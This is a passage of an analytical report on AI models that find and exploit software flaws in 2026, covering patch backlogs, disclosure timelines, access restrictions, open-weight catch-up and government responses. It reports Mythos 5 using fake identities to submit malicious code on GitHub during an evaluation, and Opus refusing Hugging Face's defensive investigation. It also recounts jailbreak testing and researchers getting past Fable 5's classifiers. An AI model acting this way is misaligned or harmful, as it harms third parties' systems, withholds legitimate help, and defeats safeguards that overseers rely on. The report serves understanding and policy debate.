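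Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic did not say how many of the 2,000 Cloudflare had fixed, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Mozilla's. But a company that runs software on its own servers can install a fix as soon as it has tested it, without waiting for customers to update.

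Anthropic said its business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, even though Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than Opus 4.7. No outside party checked how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were, but the size of the gap suggests that repair depends more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaws. Anthropic later said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

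### Volunteers with too many reports

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could design patches. Even before Mythos, many were sorting through poor AI-generated reports from other people. The Cloud Security Alliance worried that maintainers would overlook good reports among the bad ones. If that happened often enough, AI could make open-source software less secure even while finding more real flaws.

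Slower reporting protects maintainers from overload, but the flaws stay in the software for longer. Curl's maintainers chose a different compromise. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because of what they called an "avalanche" of reports. This saves them the work of handling these flaws in secret, but attackers can read the reports at the same time as the developers. That is probably a good compromise for flaws that are hard to exploit, though it depends on rating their severity correctly.

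Anthropic is meanwhile giving maintainers less time to fix flaws. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give system owners time to install it.

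A shorter limit makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw within three months, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But it will also put more pressure on the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down. The company says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, which may matter more to volunteers with full-time jobs than the number of days they are given.

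### The record by November

Anthropic (2026) updated its open-source figures on 2 November. They cover all severities and include findings by its other models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a patch tripled. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

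Waiting solved less of the problem than Anthropic had hoped in May. The 90 days for every report in the May column had run out by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, which is very unlikely, 967 of the 1,596 would still have had no patch in November. Some of the 967 may have been duplicates, false alarms or flaws fixed quietly, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

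VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reached a harsher verdict using Anthropic's public ledger, which records the status of individual findings. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had marked only 217 findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported but not fixed. VulnCheck complained that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws.

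Cornelißen compared this with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had used the less favourable of two counts. The dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. By that count there were 421 patches at Garrity's September review, so maintainers had added 208 since then, not 15. Anthropic's ledger is a poor measure of how fast flaws are fixed, though Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by explaining why its two totals differ so much.

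VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers was better supported. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and by then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had agreed to take them. It later found that many of them duplicated one another. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has its own interest in the argument.

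Microsoft has no such shortage of staff. It fixed around 100 flaws a month in 2025. In 2026 it fixed nearly 200 in June, more than 570 in July and 398 in August, according to the security journalist Krebs (2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes*). It fixed 974 in September (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*), more than 1,400 in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*) and 1,093 in November. Microsoft credited AI with finding so many flaws.

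Microsoft's customers still have to test and install these fixes. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes together, so customers don't face 1,400 separate installations, but a larger bundle has more changes that could break something. Security experts told Krebs in September that many organisations were already struggling to keep up. A software maker that uses AI to write patches faster can therefore move the delay to its customers, who may not have the same tools or staff.

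### How soon attacks begin

On the evening of 20 October, the maintainers of the programming language PHP warned users to prepare for an update that would fix two critical flaws. They released it the next day. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly 70 percent of websites needed the update. OpenAI had taken part in the research and in warning those affected.

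Attackers were trying to use the flaws within hours, in some cases with tools they had written with AI. A researcher at the security company watchTowr had seen no successful attack by then but did not expect that to last (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). Website owners who normally install updates once a month could not finish in time. The PHP project no longer supports version 8.1 or older, so owners running those versions had no patch from the project to install.

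Attacks have almost certainly become faster, but the statistics may exaggerate by how much. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote that the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working attack had fallen from 771 days in 2018 to less than ten hours. It took these figures from a security company's blog. Such medians usually leave out flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority. Recent flaws also haven't existed long enough to show long delays. A flaw disclosed in January 2026 can't add a delay of 771 days to the statistics until 2028.

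The Alliance also wrote that attackers exploit 28.3 percent of CVEs within a day of disclosure. The figure probably covers only the CVEs that attackers do exploit, which would fit VulnCheck's count for 2025. It can't cover all CVEs if attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of them.

Patching is slow by comparison. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the ratings agency Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Attackers do not need to turn a patch into an exploit within hours if many systems are still unpatched weeks later.

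### When patching is too slow

During the PHP emergency, European Union cybersecurity officials told organisations that could not apply the fixes to take their websites offline, according to KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*. Hundreds of sites went offline. Taking a site offline stops an attack but also stops the service, so it suits a council's website better than a hospital's records system. Cloudflare took a less drastic measure, adding rules that blocked malicious requests before they reached its customers' sites. Such rules give organisations more time to apply the fixes, though an attacker may find a request that the rules don't block.

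For machines that owners can't patch quickly, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends separating them from the rest of the network, giving each user and program only the access it needs, and keeping detailed logs. Anthropic refers defenders to similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the American standards agency NIST, including a second login check besides a password. These measures can stop an intruder from getting much further, though they don't remove the flaw. They also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

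Owners can also start with the flaws that attackers are already using. CISA keeps a list of these flaws and sets deadlines for American federal agencies to fix them. It gave agencies until the end of November to fix the Outlook flaw, about three weeks after Microsoft released the patch. By mid-October 2026, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to the list that year, and a researcher at the security company Fortra told Krebs that customers should patch those first. But a flaw gets onto the list only after someone has noticed an attack, so patching in this order can't protect the first victims.

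Regular updates work well for only some kinds of software. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti said that roughly four in ten of the year's exploited flaws were in operating systems, browsers and similar software that organisations can patch continuously. Another 44 percent were in devices at the edge of a network and in tools for remote access or IT management (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Goettl advised owners to find these systems and check whether outsiders can reach them, as well as patching them.

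### Who is ahead

Microsoft's record is the best evidence that a large increase in patches does not necessarily lead to a large increase in attacks. By 30 November the company had published 5,552 flaws for the year, 4.7 times as many as in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026). It had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. If attackers were using AI to turn large numbers of Microsoft's patches into attacks, the number of flaws marked as exploited should have risen, unless most of the attacks went unnoticed.

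This doesn't mean that Microsoft's customers are patching flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Attackers may have ignored most of the new flaws because the old ones still worked. To find out, researchers would need to measure how many machines were still vulnerable when the first exploit for each flaw appeared, and how many of those machines attackers reached. Anthropic's count of patches doesn't measure this, because it includes a flaw once the maintainers release a fix, even if nobody installs it. Its open-source figures also leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

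The danger from the 4,458 unpatched open-source flaws is also hard to judge. Anthropic keeps the details secret, and most of the flaws may never matter to an attacker. But an attacker who searched the same projects with a similar model would probably find many of the same flaws, so the backlog will become much more dangerous once many attackers have such a model.

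## How long restricted access could keep the ability from attackers

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time, but the restriction helps only until attackers can get Mythos or a comparable model. They could misuse someone's access to Mythos or steal the model. They could also use a rival company's model, download an open-weight one, or wait for Anthropic to sell its own more widely.

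### Access through a contractor

People without permission were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly for two weeks. The channel's members gather information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and they proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

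This took little hacking. One member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic's and had working credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. The group reportedly used the model for nothing more harmful than building simple websites. But Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder.

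Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The group used the model where it was already running, and nobody has reported that they copied its files. Anthropic could therefore shut them out once it knew about them, whereas someone who stole the files could keep using the model indefinitely. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, which is a reason to doubt the monitoring Anthropic relied on to detect misuse.

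David Lindner of Contrast Security thought a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model if "some random Discord online forum" did. He had no direct evidence, but the worry is reasonable, since an intelligence agency has more skill and a stronger motive than a group of hobbyists. If he was right, the restriction failed to keep the model from one of the most capable attackers, though it may still have kept it from ordinary criminals.

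### OpenAI's GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 around 23 April, just over two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview in hacking ability.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI let the public use its model, but it varied the safeguards by user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got a version that blocked most requests for help with hacking. Security workers who proved their identity and purpose could get a version that refused less. Some defenders of critical infrastructure could also try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive but was no better at hacking.

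OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The ordinary version would not write an exploit for it. The version for verified defenders wrote one and ran it on a practice server, but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site. A criminal would therefore have much to gain from a verified defender's account. Starting in June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to have logins that resist phishing.

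Most people had only the filtered version. The calm after the release, which some sceptics cited, is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's filters than about what criminals would do with an unfiltered model.

OpenAI later passed the level Mythos Preview had reached in April. By November, its GPT-6 Cyber had scored 61 percent on Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the two companies' scores on this test come from different tasks. Irregular had told Epoch AI in June that the scores were comparable, and the gap is large in any case. Anthropic could no longer keep the ability from attackers by itself, because that now also depended on OpenAI's vetting and filters.

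### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards of this kind depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. The developer can then read requests, block dangerous answers, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer loses all these options when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can copy them and run the model in private.

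A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but someone who has the weights can often undo that training, and may not need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but that AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

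*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that few people have the hardware to run a large model, so most people who run a model themselves must use a smaller, usually weaker one. This would stop a teenager with a laptop, but probably not a criminal gang, which can rent computing power. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

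To measure how far open-weight models lag, AISI looks for an earlier closed model that did about equally well and compares the release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months. On the 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then got stuck. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a lag of almost seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

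AISI trusts the result from the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly closer behind than it estimated.

Other estimates were similar. In early June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag at five to seven months (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Later that month, CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* put it at six to eight months. Using Epoch AI's index of many hacking tests, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

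The table shows when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview if it took as long as these estimates suggest, counting from 7 April. The last row is Dario Amodei's guess in May about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

| Estimate | Lag | A match for Mythos Preview due |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Figueiredo, quoting Strait | 5–7 months | September to November 2026 |
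| Barry | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| CyberScoop | 6–8 months | October to December 2026 |
| Amodei | 6–12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |

AISI warned against using its figure this way. It had compared GLM-5.2 with models released before Mythos Preview, and nobody knew whether open-weight developers could repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. They would take much longer if they followed the older trend. Epoch's trend line did not reach Mythos Preview's level until November 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027.

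In July it seemed they might take that long. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the best earlier open-weight model's score as 24 percent. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

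Mythos Preview's score on the same test in May works out to 44 to 51 percent counting completed exploits, or 62 percent counting average progress towards them. Kimi K3 was still clearly behind on both measures after three and a half months.

On 30 September, just under six months after the April announcement, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. Anthropic said the model had reached the class of Mythos and had weak safeguards.

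Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous. Epoch's estimate is slightly less alarming. GLM-5.3 was out by 30 September, so a lag of six to seven months puts it level with models from March at the latest, just before Mythos Preview appeared. If Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model was probably slightly less capable than Mythos Preview. But both assessments suggest that open-weight models were catching up with April's leap much faster than the older trend implied.

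### Anthropic's own release

Meanwhile, Anthropic itself had released a Mythos model to the public. On 22 May, it wrote that "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now strong enough for general release.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards and was available only to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both models cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

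The two statements may be consistent. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on them. In May it also said it hoped to release such models soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) nevertheless noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The short interval left outsiders little time to test the finished system.

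Anthropic's reported tests were encouraging but incomplete. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to get round the safeguards. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known tricks for doing so, and the model complied with none of its single-message harmful requests. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such methods and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch anyone using them.

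On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon told American officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. The next day the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House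 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that a source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness".

Amazon got Fable 5 to do something that Anthropic had meant to block, but apparently nothing that needed a model like Mythos. The evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic had shown the report to, though CyberScoop also wrote that older models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change.

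Strict safeguards can hinder defenders too. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Opus refused because of its safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*.

Vetting users also does not control what a model does while an approved user is running it. In several incidents in 2026, models under test reached other people's real systems. For example, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that Anthropic called this severe misbehaviour.

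Anthropic kept the same division between its public and restricted models in later versions. In November, the public could use Fable 5.2 with safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on Irregular's test, more than two and a half times Mythos Preview's score, and cost less than a third as much per token.

Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's ordinary models, scored 67.6 percent on the same test with its safeguards off. So by then an ordinary Claude model was far better at hacking than the one Anthropic had withheld in April, and only the safeguards kept its users from that ability. Judging by Anthropic's September report on misuse, the company's safeguards worked fairly well until the summer, though it can report only the misuse it detects.

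### "Not years, it is months"

The Five Eyes agencies issued their warning on 22 June, while Fable 5 was offline. They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) names no model and does not specify how many months or who would have the ability by then.

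CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that hacking abilities like Fable 5's would be widely available to the public within the year. If so, the agencies were probably right, since Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's class 100 days later. But the agencies' wording was so vague that almost any progress would have matched it.

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee in the US House of Representatives, said China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American models. "Weeks" was wrong, at least for hacking, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still far behind a month later. By the autumn a Chinese model had roughly caught up with the American models of April, but the American companies had advanced further by then.

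### The length of the head start

Project Glasswing's launch partners had a head start of about six months, from 7 April to 30 September, when attackers could download GLM-5.3, a model that Anthropic considered comparable to Mythos Preview. The head start was slightly longer if GLM-5.3 was less capable, as Epoch's figures suggest. Anthropic's staff had about seven months, because they had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June had four months at most. Other defenders had no head start with Mythos, though they could use weaker public models and install the patches the programme produced.

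These figures measure when a substitute became available, not when attackers began to use one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a particular attacker needs to find a good enough substitute by any route. A spy who obtained an approved user's credentials in April would not have had to wait. A ransomware gang might need months after September to build a good harness and learn what the model does badly.

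Defenders also need time to use their access to find and patch flaws. The head start was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in its browser, but much too short for many volunteer projects. A month after the head start ended, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no patch.

Each stronger model starts a new period in which restricted access can keep its hacking ability from attackers. If open-weight developers stay six to seven months behind, then by May or June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5.2.

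## Who got access, and what governments did

In April, Anthropic decided largely by itself who could have Mythos Preview, and therefore whose software the model would protect. Within two months, finance ministers, regulators and the White House all wanted to take part in that decision.

### American companies first

All the launch partners Anthropic named in April were American, and JPMorgan was the only bank among them. On 11 May, S&P Global (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY had since confirmed that they also had access. Euro area banks still had no access on 8 May.

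European banks benefited a little from other companies' access. The Dutch bank ING was working with suppliers that had the model, and the chief executive of the Swiss bank UBS said the bank was in close contact with technology partners that were testing it. European customers could install patches from Microsoft or Cisco as easily as American customers could, but Microsoft was not going to search for flaws in software that a bank had written for itself.

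British banks were still waiting for access on 29 May. Andrew Bailey linked the delay to the US administration and said he couldn't explain why the process differed between companies, according to a Reuters report on WDEZ's website. Anthropic told Reuters that month that it was working with the US government to give more parties access, Insurance Journal reported. By then, the company was probably no longer deciding alone who got access.

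The same day, the Dutch research organisation TNO called for a joint European response in *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026). It argued that no single organisation could build all the necessary expertise, and that security specialists, AI researchers, software engineers, lawyers and ethicists should work together to make software secure from the start. TNO also pointed out how slowly Europe makes rules. Ursula von der Leyen announced the EU's AI Act in 2019, but it came into force only in 2024, after generative AI had become mainstream. TNO's proposal would help with new software but offered less to a bank worried about flaws in a system from the 1990s.

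On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies. This partly addressed IAPS's complaint that the first group came mostly from information technology. Many of the new members maintain software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

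Choosing partners this way makes sense when places are limited, because one fix in widely used software protects all its users, but it does little for a regional hospital with its own ageing records system. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most a thousandth of that number.

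### A security risk that agencies wanted to use

Meanwhile, the US government was treating Anthropic as both a threat and a supplier. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei had refused to back down over his concern that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

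Other parts of the government wanted Mythos anyway. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it despite the supply chain risk label, according to eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*. CISA still didn't have access in April, though an Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the agency on the model's capabilities.

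These positions are less contradictory than they look. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some military tasks. An agency with that fear can still use a model to look for flaws, because a refusal would delay the work rather than lose a battle. But the agency also has to let the model examine its systems, which would be strange if it thought the company might sabotage its own product.

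American intelligence agencies allowed the use of Mythos, even on classified systems. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests arranged through Project Glasswing. The official added that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carried the report.

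Senator Mark Warner had given a much more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The official's version seems more reliable, because Warner was repeating someone else's account in a passing remark, and "found flaws in" can easily become "broke into" when a claim is retold. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

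Even the cautious version is hard to interpret, because the official did not say how serious the flaws were, whether the model had the source code, or whether it began with access to the network. Good human testers also find flaws in large systems, sometimes quickly. The test does show that a model can find flaws in software that nobody outside government can inspect, so secrecy alone is poor protection against a spy who gets inside.

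The courts have not settled the dispute over the label. On 28 August, a federal judge in California found that one version of it was "unlawful retaliation" and did not think Anthropic's products were a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But the Pentagon had also applied the label under a separate legal rule, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that version by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon's fear about Claude's design was reasonable. The ruling, which did not concern Mythos's hacking ability, let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

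### From a draft order to an unpublished framework

By early May, the White House was considering rules for how companies release new models after safety testing. An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump dropped the draft on 21 May after AI companies and his adviser David Sacks warned that 90 days was too long for a fast-moving industry, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. But executives at several of the largest companies told officials that they couldn't put off an order forever, because the models kept getting more powerful.

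Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the new version cut the review to 30 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The head of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with officials. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

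The length of the review could have mattered a lot for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the launch partners got the model. A 30-day review would have fitted into that time. A 90-day review starting the same day, if it had worked in the same way, would have ended on 25 May and cut the partners' head start from about six months to four. In this case, a short review would have been in the interest of defenders as well as the companies.

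The export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the export order was a letter from the Commerce Department, which the government did not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified a 2018 law as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

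The department often uses such letters to stop companies from supplying chips to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, which Just Security called unprecedented. Government agencies, banks and large companies in allied countries lost access without warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

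More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to deprive defenders of them without a good reason. They were right about finding flaws but less so about writing exploits, since only GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in the university tests that May. Still, GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so an order aimed at a single company could not have kept the ability from foreigners for long.

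Before it lifted the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration approved a wider release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no company will treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). An article in Just Security had argued that a compulsory system would need a law from Congress and that courts would quickly stop one without it. But courts can do little when a company agrees to a request. The government held GPT-5.6 back for only 12 days, so the critics have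 better evidence that it had gained the power to stop a release than that it had done much harm with that power.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, wrote that the public did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Whether they can share models matters to Britain and the EU, whose agencies can test a new American model only if its developer gives them access.

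At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, this time on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). By August, members of Congress had introduced at least two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center described as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

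### Europe's five-month wait

Euro area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access to Mythos that spring, according to The Next Web. They had learned that it was finding flaws in systems European banks and public services used every day, but no European institution could see the findings. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing and patching flaws could become "structurally inadequate".

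In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, asking it to get ENISA access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its own new models, which made Anthropic look worse. The Commission's spokesperson told IAPP that once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

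At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. This took more than three months. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that the agency did not have the newer version, 5.1.

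The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The security terms may explain some of the difference, and so may the American order in June, which cut off every foreign user just as the talks were starting. The parts of the AI Act that apply to the most powerful general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August. The Commission has not said whether that helped, but it seems likely, since a company negotiates differently with a regulator that may soon be able to compel it.

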